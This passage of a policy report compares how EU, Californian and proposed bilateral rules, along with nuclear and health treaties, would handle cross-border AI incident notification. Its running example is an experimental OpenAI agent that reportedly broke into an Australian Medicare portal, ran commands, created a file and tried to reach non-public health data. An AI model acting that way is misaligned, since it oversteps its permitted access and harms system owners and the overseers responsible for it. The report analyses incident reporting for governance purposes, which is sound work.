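The AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". This means an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns "undue delay" into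 numbers:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

In each case the period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

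Only the five-day limit could have applied to the Medicare break-in. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, so a report would have been due in Brussels by 17 August, more than three weeks before anyone wrote to Canberra. But the model was experimental and OpenAI never meant to release it, so the company could have argued that the Act did not cover it. The report would have gone to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities within the EU. The Act allows but does not require the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided the two sides have an arrangement that protects it.

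California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" and sets a much higher bar. The term covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is physically injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

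On the known facts, the Medicare break-in meets none of these tests. State officials had already said that the Hugging Face breach met none of them either. Even if the break-in had qualified, the report might have stayed in the United States, because the law lets the office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. However, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority might conceivably be a foreign police force. A break-in at a statistics portal would not have posed such a risk.

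Only one of the four was written for governments to use with each other. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, would have each government report a serious incident to the other within 48 hours, through existing secure contact points. An incident qualifies if an AI system causes death or serious harm to more than one person, economic losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. The sender would summarize the failure and its impact, and say whether it has contained the failure and what will follow. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and would carry no penalty.

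The proposal covers only the United States and China. If Australia and the United States had adopted the same text, whether the Medicare incident should be reported would depend on the $200,000 loss limit. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has said reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. If the cost of an investigation counts as a loss, almost any incident that a large company takes seriously would pass the limit within a day. If it does not count, the Medicare incident probably falls short. The drafters would need to specify whether investigation costs count.

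| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Date due in the Medicare case | Would Australia have been told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and framework | None | Nobody in particular | None | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role | The EU's AI Office and authorities in member states | 17 August, if the rules covered an internal model | Only if the Commission chose to pass it on |
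| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | None; 27 August if it had qualified | No |
| The 48-hour proposal | 48 hours after the incident | The other government | 21 June, if it had qualified | Only if Australia were a party, and then probably not |

So none of these rules would have required a warning to Australia, though under two of them a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento could have learned the facts in August. This is because legislators write reporting laws to supervise companies in their own market, and a company's duty ends when it has told its supervisor. A foreign victim benefits only if the supervisor also has a duty to pass the information on.

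Australia is considering its own law. The rapid review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents involving agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but the recommendations set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Legislation may follow in 2027. An Australian reporting duty would help with the next breach of an Australian system, but it would be harder to enforce against a developer with no office or customers in Australia. Countries whose markets are too small to matter to the developer would get no help from the duty and depend on the developer's home government.

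### When the clock should start

The dates in the table differ mainly because the reporting periods start at different moments. The 48-hour proposal counts from the incident itself. For Medicare that means 21 June, more than seven weeks before OpenAI had documented the break-in, and nobody can report an incident before it has been noticed. If a deadline is sometimes impossible to meet, people will soon ignore it even when they could meet it.

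The European and Californian reporting deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident. This is fairer, but it gives a company that rarely checks its logs more time to report than one that checks daily. No law prevented OpenAI from taking up to 54 days to notice, and it might have taken longer without the Hugging Face breach. Laws that count from discovery should therefore also set how often developers must review what their agents did, at least for agents that can reach the internet. OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring and tightened network restrictions.

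Notification between governments takes longer still, because the home government's deadline can only start when it receives the company's report. If the company has five days to report and its government has another two, the foreign government might not hear until a week after discovery, which is tolerable for a statistics portal but far too long for a hospital network. It would be quicker for the company to warn the owner of the affected system directly and copy in its own government, which then alerts its counterpart. The alert between governments is a useful backup, since in September it would have reached the people whom Services Australia's inbox did not.

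### Near misses, slow harm and outages nobody can explain

According to Information Age, the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shortly before it entered the Medicare portal. A reporting rule based only on harm would not count this attempt as an incident, yet it was the best available sign of what the agent would do next. If OpenAI had been watching for failed attempts as they occurred, it could have stopped the run before the agent entered the portal. The institute heard about the attempt on 24 September, later than any of the other three organisations in OpenAI's statement.

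The OECD's definition of a "hazard" would cover this attempt, but the AI Act's "serious incident", SB 53's definitions and the 48-hour proposal would not. The argument for excluding near misses is that agents constantly run into access controls, usually for innocent reasons, and a government notified of every refusal would stop reading the notices. A narrower test would be whether the agent kept trying to get around a control after the system had refused it. This would exclude ordinary refusals but still cover the case at the institute.

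Slow harm is more difficult to report because there may be no single incident to which a date can be given. When a coding model repeats one flaw for many customers over a year, each copy is a minor fault, and nothing goes wrong on any particular day. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", but SB 53's catastrophic risks must come from a single incident, and a limit of 48 hours after the incident cannot be applied when harm accumulates. Governments would probably do better to share such findings routinely, perhaps every month, and to agree on how many organisations must be affected before a finding becomes a formal notice. The Australian breaches show why a count is useful. Each agency could have regarded its own case as minor, but together the cases showed that one developer's agents had strayed into government systems in at least six places.

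Other events have no known cause when the warning would be due. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

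The grounding of flights easily exceeded the 48-hour proposal's one-hour threshold for disruption. But the proposal applies only where an AI system caused the disruption, and in the first hours nobody could have said that one had. The EU code handles this somewhat better because it lets the reporting period start on reasonable suspicion. In November, though, many people suspected AI, and their suspicions appear to have been mostly wrong.

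The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch software flaws, and organisations are rushing because AI has found so many. An AI system therefore contributed to the outage "indirectly", the word both the OECD and the AI Act use in their definitions of an incident. It would make no sense to report a botched software update as an AI incident on that basis. A good definition would require that the AI system's own output or action caused the harm, without a string of independent human decisions in between.

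The decision to report an unexplained outage is better made without asking whether AI was involved. A government could tell its neighbours that a major service is down, that it does not know the cause and that it has no evidence of an attack. This gives them the information they most want without committing the government to anything. If an AI system is later found responsible, the government can send a notice under the AI rules, with the deadline counted from that finding.

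### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a government, or a developer on its behalf, screens 1,000 suspicious events in a year, and five are serious enough to report to another state. The screening flags 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

The screening flags 4.5 of the five serious events on average (0.90 × 5). It also flags about 50 of the 995 harmless ones (0.05 × 995 = 49.75). The share of alerts that are real is therefore

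4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.75) = 4.5 ÷ 54.25 ≈ 0.083

or about one in twelve. The result surprises many people, because a test that is right 95% of the time about harmless events sounds as if it should be right most of the time when it raises an alarm. It is not, because harmless events outnumber serious ones by 199 to one, and a small share of a very large group can exceed nearly all of a tiny one.

The recipient has to check each alert. Services Australia needed four days from reading OpenAI's email to confirm the flaw, even with analysts working overnight. At that rate, checking 54 alerts one after another would take more than seven months, and about 50 of them would be false alarms. Long before then, staff would start to assume that new alerts were false and react slowly to the real ones.

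Some improvements help more than others:

| Screening | Alerts per year | Share that are real | Serious events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: flags 90% of serious events and 5% of harmless ones | 54 | 1 in 12 | 0.5 |
| Flags every serious event and 5% of harmless ones | 55 | 1 in 11 | 0 |
| Flags 90% of serious events and 1% of harmless ones | 14 | Nearly 1 in 3 | 0.5 |
| Two checks in a row, each as good as the original | 6 or 7 | About 5 in 8 | About 1 |

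Reducing false alarms improves the quality of the alerts far more than catching every serious event, which barely changes it. A second check improves it most, but also raises the chance that a serious event goes unreported from 10% to 19%. These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently. Two teams that read the same logs with the same assumptions would probably share some errors, so the true gain would be smaller.

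Governments can also improve the odds by being more selective about which events they screen. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates were serious events instead of five, the original test would produce 45 real alerts and 47.5 false ones, so nearly half would be real. Governments can move in that direction by screening only events with a definite foreign connection, such as an agent that entered another state's system, and excluding unusual behaviour that stayed inside the laboratory.

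This matters more as developers search on a larger scale. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs. An automated filter that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs, about as many as all the candidates in the example. The first stage of any such system will have to be automatic and stay inside the company. Governments can agree on what happens to the few events that remain.

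### Two levels of warning

The arithmetic suggests that a single threshold would work poorly. A low one would give recipients too many false alarms, while a high one, like California's, would leave them to learn about an incident like the Medicare one from the newspapers. With two levels, governments could act early on weak evidence without treating every message as a crisis. Nuclear and health agreements already require states to judge which events to report. The planned US–China channel still has no published threshold.

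The lower level would be a heads-up between technical staff, due within 48 hours of a developer finding that its agent had entered, or persistently tried to enter, a non-public system in another country. Nobody would have to judge how serious the event was. The sender would name the system and the dates, state what it did not yet know, and send the message to the recipient's cyber response team. A false alarm would take up a few hours of an analyst's time.

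A formal notification to the government's contact point would need firmer facts. Governments could agree on a short list, any item of which would be enough:

- the agent ran commands or changed files
- it obtained credentials or personal information
- it reached several organisations in the same country
- it disrupted an essential service
- the sender cannot confirm that the activity has stopped.

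Either side could trigger the formal notice, because the owner of the system may discover something that the developer's logs do not show. Under the last item, a sender who is unsure whether an agent is still active should assume that it is and send the formal notice.

Under these rules, a heads-up about the Medicare portal would have been due by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI's email. The formal notice would have been due almost immediately, because the company's logs recorded commands and a new file on the server. The failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would have required only a heads-up. The rules would not have led to any warning in the weeks before OpenAI detected the activity.

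Companies have a serious objection to early reporting, because a message sent with half the facts may become evidence against them. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and a lawyer aware of this will advise a company to say as little as possible until the investigation is over. The 48-hour proposal addresses this by making reports voluntary and free of penalties. But OpenAI's email to Services Australia was also voluntary under the rules above, and it took 29 days.

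As a compromise, a government could promise not to use a company's honest warning as an admission, even if the warning turned out to be wrong. It could still investigate the breach using logs and other evidence, and punish a company that knew of a break-in and kept quiet. Companies would probably accept this more readily than an unlimited duty to report, though prosecutors may dislike giving up a document that sets out what the company knew and when.

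## Duties to notify other states of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments already have binding duties to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Under both systems, the state where the event began decides whether it is serious enough to report, usually while the facts are still unclear. Both systems have worked much better for routine events than for embarrassing ones.

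### The nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23am on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff first looked for a leak in their own plant. Swedish diplomats then asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

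Other governments wanted a rule against such silence, and they agreed on one within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, held a special session of its General Conference that adopted the treaty in September 1986, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must notify others when an event meets four conditions:

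1. There is an accident at a reactor, fuel plant or waste site, or in the transport or use of radioactive material, and the state or a person or company under its jurisdiction or control is responsible for the activity.
2. The accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed a border, or may do so.
4. The release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

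Nuclear weapons are not on the list. States may report weapons accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would.

The responsible state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", but the treaty sets no deadline in hours. The initial message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly provide details of the facility, the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and any protective steps taken or planned. It has to share only what it knows at the time and can give an "assumed" cause, but it must send updates as the emergency develops. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about deadlines that require companies to know the root cause too early.

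The state can notify its neighbours directly or through the IAEA. The agency must immediately inform all parties to the treaty, its member states, any other country at risk and the relevant international organisations of any notification it receives. It gives fuller details to any member state or treaty party that asks. A small country therefore gets the warning even if it has no useful contacts in the government that reported the accident.

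A separate scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), rates how severe an event was. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider the effect on people and the environment, the condition of the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, so an event that hurt nobody can still receive a rating.

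States use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) voluntarily, mainly to explain events to the public, and a rating does not trigger the duty to notify. It would make a poor trigger because early ratings can be too low, as they were after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. Japanese regulators rated the accident 4 on 12 March, the day after the tsunami, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. If the duty had started at level 5, Japan would not have had to warn other countries until a week after the tsunami.

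### A release that no state has acknowledged

In early October 2017, laboratories in many European countries found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. The amounts were too small to harm anyone there, and no government had reported an accident. By November the French nuclear safety institute, IRSN, had traced the release to an area between the Volga and the Ural mountains. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that its plants were the source. In 2019 a large group of scientists led by IRSN's Olivier Masson concluded that the material had most likely come from the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, but no state has accepted responsibility.

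Other countries detected this release, as they had the one in 1986, but that did not lead to a notification. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia would have had a legal defence, because the treaty covers only accidents that could matter for safety in another state. IRSN estimated that a release of this size would have called for protective measures within a few kilometres of the source, but the levels measured abroad were arguably too low to matter for safety there. If a treaty on AI incidents set its threshold with a similar word, such as "significant", a reluctant state could use the same defence.

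A state can also interfere with detection. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian weapons test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Within days, several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data.

### The health regulations, step by step

The International Health Regulations bind 197 states. Until 2005 they covered only a short list of diseases, which did not include SARS because it was new. The SARS epidemic began in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. In 2005, after the epidemic, governments rewrote the regulations to cover any event that may become an international public health emergency, including chemical and radiation events.

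Once national officials hear of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it, according to a 2006 article, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. The chart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* lists a few diseases that a state must always report, among them SARS, polio caused by the wild virus and any new type of human influenza. For other events, officials work through four questions. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, and PAHO's *Risk assessment* sets them out. In plain words, they are:

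- Could the event do serious harm to people's health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other governments likely to respond by restricting travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Otherwise, officials reassess the event when they learn more.

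Each state names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at all times and that sends the notification. In the UK, the focal point is part of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Under UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point's staff write the notification with disease experts, and the health ministry must approve it. The people who would face the political consequences therefore have a chance to delay the notification, although the 24-hour limit still applies.

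Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO may act on news reports, tips from doctors and other unofficial sources without waiting for a state to notify it. WHO must first ask the state concerned about the report, and that state has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply what it knows. A country that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so WHO can learn of an outbreak from the countries it spreads to.

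WHO generally keeps a state's notification from other governments until one of several conditions applies, such as WHO declaring an international emergency or confirming that the disease is spreading across borders. States can therefore report a doubtful event without immediately alarming their trading partners, but those partners may hear later than they would like. Under the nuclear treaty, by contrast, the IAEA forwards every notification at once.

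### What changed in 2024

WHO's member states adopted amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024, and these took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Two of the amendments, marked in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), change "may" to "should" in the rules on notification. A state that lacks the information to answer the four questions should now keep WHO advised. If a state refuses WHO's offer of help in assessing an event, WHO should now share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to support implementation.

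The deadline for notification did not change. During the negotiations, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed that the main article on notification require an assessment within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the information, and Russia and Malaysia proposed much the same (WHO, 2023). The final article contains no such limit. Governments still have 24 hours to notify after they finish the assessment, so a slow assessment can delay notification.

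*Update from the World Health Organization*, a 2026 presentation by Shideed and Barragán Montes, counted 184 of the 197 states as bound by the new text. Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Italy and the United States were among those still applying an older version. Because Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier set of amendments, the new text was due to take effect for them later, on 19 September 2026, unless they objected by March.

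*The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the US health department, says the government refused the amendments because they would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text of the regulations does not support this, since it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The United States remains bound by the older version, which has the same 24-hour rule. But if a treaty that only requires states to share information can draw this objection, an AI agreement could too, so its drafters would be wise to say explicitly that a notification gives nobody power over the sender's companies.

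### How quickly states report outbreaks

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks reported to WHO between 2017 and 2019. For the 232 with usable dates, WHO received the report a median of three days after national authorities learned of the outbreak. A quarter of reports took nine days or more. The rules allow states 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO, or three days in total, so many reports were probably late. The comparison is rough because the dataset may include outbreaks that states had no duty to report.

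| Year the outbreak began | Median days from first case to detection | Median days from detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Detection became much faster while notification became slower. After adjusting for region, income, type of disease and other factors, Impouma and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.40 for notification in 2019 compared with 2017, meaning that on any given day a known but unreported outbreak was about 60% less likely to be reported in 2019. One possible reason is that authorities who hear of an outbreak earlier know less about it and take longer to decide. The reporting delay matters less if the whole process is faster, and adding the medians suggests that the total time fell from about 15 days to roughly 8.

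Richer countries did not notify measurably faster than poorer ones, so money may not be the main obstacle. However, the study could include only outbreaks that reached WHO's database, so it misses the worst delays, those for outbreaks that nobody ever reported.

PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024) covers 169 events in the Americas in the year to July 2024. National authorities were the first source for 133 of them, or 79%. PAHO also screened about 2.27 million news articles and other items, found 1,999 possible signals, and asked governments to verify 35. Governments answered 31 of those requests. Filtering in stages helps a health agency avoid the many false alarms that a single sensitive test would produce.

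Of the 169 events, 90 turned out to be of international concern. States were therefore willing to report many events that proved less important, and PAHO could cope with a false alarm rate of nearly half. Most of the confirmed events involved familiar infections such as dengue and measles, which embarrass a government less than a new virus or a laboratory accident would.

The focal points themselves are fairly reliable. PAHO, which has tested them for 18 years, found in December 2024 that 24 of 35 countries answered an email within an hour and 32 within a day. In a 2023 test, it could not reach six of the 35 by both telephone and email.

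### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan posted a notice on its website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO's office in China found the notice, and WHO headquarters picked up a report of the cluster from ProMED, an email service for disease specialists. WHO therefore first learned of the cluster from public sources, not from a notification by China. On 1 January WHO asked the Chinese authorities to verify the reports. They supplied information on 3 January, although the limit for responding is 24 hours.

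The more damaging delay probably came afterwards. The regulations require a state to keep sending timely and detailed information, including laboratory results. Government laboratories in China had decoded the virus's genome by early January, according to a later Associated Press investigation, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. China says that it shared information openly and without delay, and outsiders still cannot establish exactly what its officials knew and when.

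WHO's monitoring could reveal an outbreak but not what was in the laboratories' files. Similarly, the victim of an AI incident might notice an intrusion but would still depend on the developer to explain it.

### Why states stay silent

Reporting an outbreak can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing their country for good science. The International Health Regulations are meant to avoid unnecessary interference with trade and travel, but WHO cannot stop a government from closing its borders.

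Governments can withhold information even from their own people to avoid embarrassment. Officials held the May Day parade in Kyiv five days after the Chernobyl explosion, about 100 kilometres away. A more respectable reason to wait is uncertainty, since officials may look foolish if they report an event that proves harmless. Governments may also worry about liability, although it seems to have cost states little so far. No country brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl.

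A simple calculation shows why independent detection matters. Let L be what a state loses by reporting, mainly in trade and travel, and let P be the extra penalty if others catch it hiding the event, such as lost trust. If q is the chance that outsiders find out, silence costs q × (L + P) on average, and reporting costs L. Reporting is cheaper when

q × (L + P) > L, or q > L ÷ (L + P).

Suppose L is 100 and P is 50. The state does better by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 100 ÷ 150, or two in three. If states that report also receive help worth 40, their net loss from reporting falls to 60, and the threshold falls to 60 ÷ 150, or two in five. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the domestic harm from silence. It also assumes that discovery has consequences. After the ruthenium release, q was close to 1, but P was apparently so small that the state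 still did better by staying silent.

Governments have tried to raise the reward for reporting, with little success so far. *International Health Regulations*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility as an insurance scheme meant partly to encourage early notification. For most diseases it paid out only after an outbreak had lasted twelve weeks and killed a set number of people, so a country gained nothing from a prompt warning. The Bank closed the scheme in 2021. Negotiators are now working on an exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They aim to finish in May 2027.

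A comparable reward for reporting AI incidents might be early access to other states' findings, or technical help with containing the damage.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Other states can detect a nuclear accident or disease outbreak themselves when fallout reaches their instruments or infected travellers reach their hospitals. Many AI problems give no outward sign. If a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, or that someone has tampered with its training data, people abroad have almost no way to notice. A duty to notify other states of such findings would therefore depend almost entirely on domestic law that makes the company tell its own government.

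Agents that enter foreign systems are different, because they leave traces in the victims' logs. GovAI found that some of the affected companies had helped uncover recent incidents. The Medicare break-in left evidence on an Australian server from the first morning, but nobody in the government noticed it before OpenAI wrote. Unlike a radiation monitor, which sounds an alarm by itself, a log is useful only if somebody keeps and reads it. The log may also show only that an intruder used a rented server, not that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

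The verification procedure in the health regulations would help with this. A government that found an unexplained intrusion could send the times and network addresses to the governments of the countries where the main AI developers are based. Those governments would ask the companies to search their records, and would have to send at least a first reply within 24 hours. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for contact with Australian systems suggests that companies can answer such questions if they have kept the records. The procedure would not have helped with Medicare, because Australia did not know there was anything to ask about.

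Under the nuclear treaty, a state with no nuclear industry can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system for it if it borders a nuclear state that has not joined the treaty. The equivalent for AI would help countries that cannot do their own monitoring to keep and search logs. It would have to be open to far more countries, because an agent can come from a state that is not a neighbour.

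Reactors are also easier to supervise than models. About 400 power reactors operate in some 30 countries, each licensed and at a fixed site. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run copies that no regulator knows about. This problem is smaller for the most capable models, which a few companies run on their own or rented computers, but the best open models are only some months behind. The health regulations show that a duty to notify can work without a list of possible sources, since an outbreak can start anywhere. But they depend on doctors and laboratories to report cases, and few countries have a similar reporting system for AI.

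A health event also has a location, and the state where it occurs must report it. An AI incident can span several countries. The Medicare break-in involved an American company and an Australian server, and an agent could just as easily run in a data centre in a third country. The nuclear treaty suits such cases better because its duty covers companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Under that wording, the United States would have been responsible for warning other states about OpenAI's agent wherever the agent ran.

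AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose or a case count, so governments would find it hard to agree on a scale like INES. The four health questions need no measurements, and they can be applied to the Medicare case.

| Question, adapted to AI | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No: the agent apparently reached no patient records |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: it was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website |
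| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes, if "spread" includes the same developer's agents entering systems elsewhere, as they had at Hugging Face |
| Is there a significant risk of trade or travel restrictions? | Probably not |

Two answers are yes, so the event would have qualified. The warning would have been due by 15 August, allowing 48 hours from 12 August to assess the event and another 24 to notify. This result depends on how governments define "spread" and on someone recognising that the event was unusual, which Australian officials found difficult. OpenAI's staff were better placed to judge that because they knew what their other agents had done.

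Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks also leave more time for warnings than AI agents do. Chernobyl's fallout took about two days to set off alarms in Sweden, and an infection usually needs days to spread, so a warning within 72 hours can still protect people. An agent can finish its work in minutes, so notification would seldom save the first victim. It would mainly help that victim repair the damage and let others check whether the same agent had reached their systems.

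Finally, neither treaty deals with harm that a state causes deliberately. If an intelligence service used an AI agent to enter a foreign ministry's network, its government would not report it under any agreement. The drafters of the nuclear treaty avoided a similar problem by making notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary. An AI agreement would probably also need an exclusion for secret operations, which a government could then use to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident.

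## Hotlines and contact lists between governments

A government that decides to send a warning still has to get it to someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email about Medicare reached the right agency but sat unread. Governments have two established ways to avoid this. A hotline is a standing connection between two governments for emergencies, and a contact list shows each member government whom to contact in the others.

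### The parts of a channel

Two governments have to settle seven things before a channel between them will work in an emergency. The examples below come from two links between Washington and Moscow: the leaders' hotline of 1963 and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices the two governments agreed to open in 1987.

| Part | What the governments must agree | Working example |
|---|---|---|
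| People | Which office answers, and at what hours | The American center has officers on watch day and night |
| Identity | How the recipient knows that a message is genuine | On the 1963 line, only the two governments held the matching code tapes |
| Format and language | What a message contains and who translates it | On the 1963 line, each side wrote in its own language |
| Encryption | How to keep outsiders from reading it | Each code tape worked for one use only |
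| Backup routes | What happens if the main route fails | A radio circuit stood by in case the 1963 cable broke |
| Tests | How often the two ends check the line | The centers exchange a test every two hours |
| Authority to reply | Who may answer without asking a superior | The centers send routine notices without a leader's approval |

The United States and the Soviet Union created the leaders' line with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which they signed that June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In it, each government promised to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The line carried text between teleprinters and was never a telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

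Officials in Moscow wrote in Russian and officials in Washington wrote in English, and each side's own staff translated the messages it received. A nervous sender therefore did not have to write in a foreign language, and the recipient could check the original wording. Each government also gave the other, free of charge, four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet.

The code tapes hid the content of messages and confirmed who had sent them. Each government made the tapes for its outgoing messages and gave copies to the other government's embassy, which sent them home. If a message decoded into sensible Russian, it had almost certainly come from someone who held the Soviet copy. A later *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union kept the method. Digital signatures can now confirm identity more easily, but two governments still have to exchange the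 keys beforehand by a route that both trust.

By the 1980s the line had two satellite circuits as well as a cable, and the governments had added fax machines that could send maps and charts, according to the State Department. Since 2008 the line has carried email over a secure computer link.

Authority to reply is the hardest part of the leaders' hotline to copy. Only a head of government can answer a message addressed to one, and advisers will want to debate the wording first. That delay may be acceptable when the subject is war, but it would make the hotline a poor way to find out whether an AI agent is still running on a hospital's server.

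### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed two centers that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Three events that autumn strengthened the case, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a real strike.

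The senators wanted staff at the centers to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, and the agreement of 15 September 1987 limited the centers mainly to passing on the notices that arms control treaties required. The narrow role probably helped the centers last, because a watch officer who forwards a notice in a set format does not have to negotiate or wait for instructions, and governments could later add new kinds of notice without redesigning the system.

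The American center is a room in the State Department. A handful of officers staff it at any time, and it has two backup sites and both satellite and undersea cable links to Russia, according to Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*. The officers translate notices in six languages, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. The Russian center is part of the defence ministry.

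The American center handled about 5,000 notices in 2022, including some from countries other than Russia, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

| Subject of the notices, 2022 | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear weapons (New START treaty) | 891 | 1,182 |
| Military forces and exercises in Europe (Vienna Document) | 1,561 | 36 |
| Conventional weapons in Europe | 844 | 55 |
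| Chemical weapons | 77 | 122 |
| Missile and rocket launches (Hague Code of Conduct) | 66 | 114 |
| Nuclear test treaties | 8 | 8 |
| Service and other messages | 10 | 2 |

These figures apparently exclude the two-hourly tests. There are 12 tests a day, or 4,380 a year, which is nearly as many as the notices. From 2017 to 2022 the center handled 12,892 notices under New START but only 26 about cyber matters. The officers therefore had much practice in running the line but very little in describing a computer intrusion, which is closer to what an AI incident would require.

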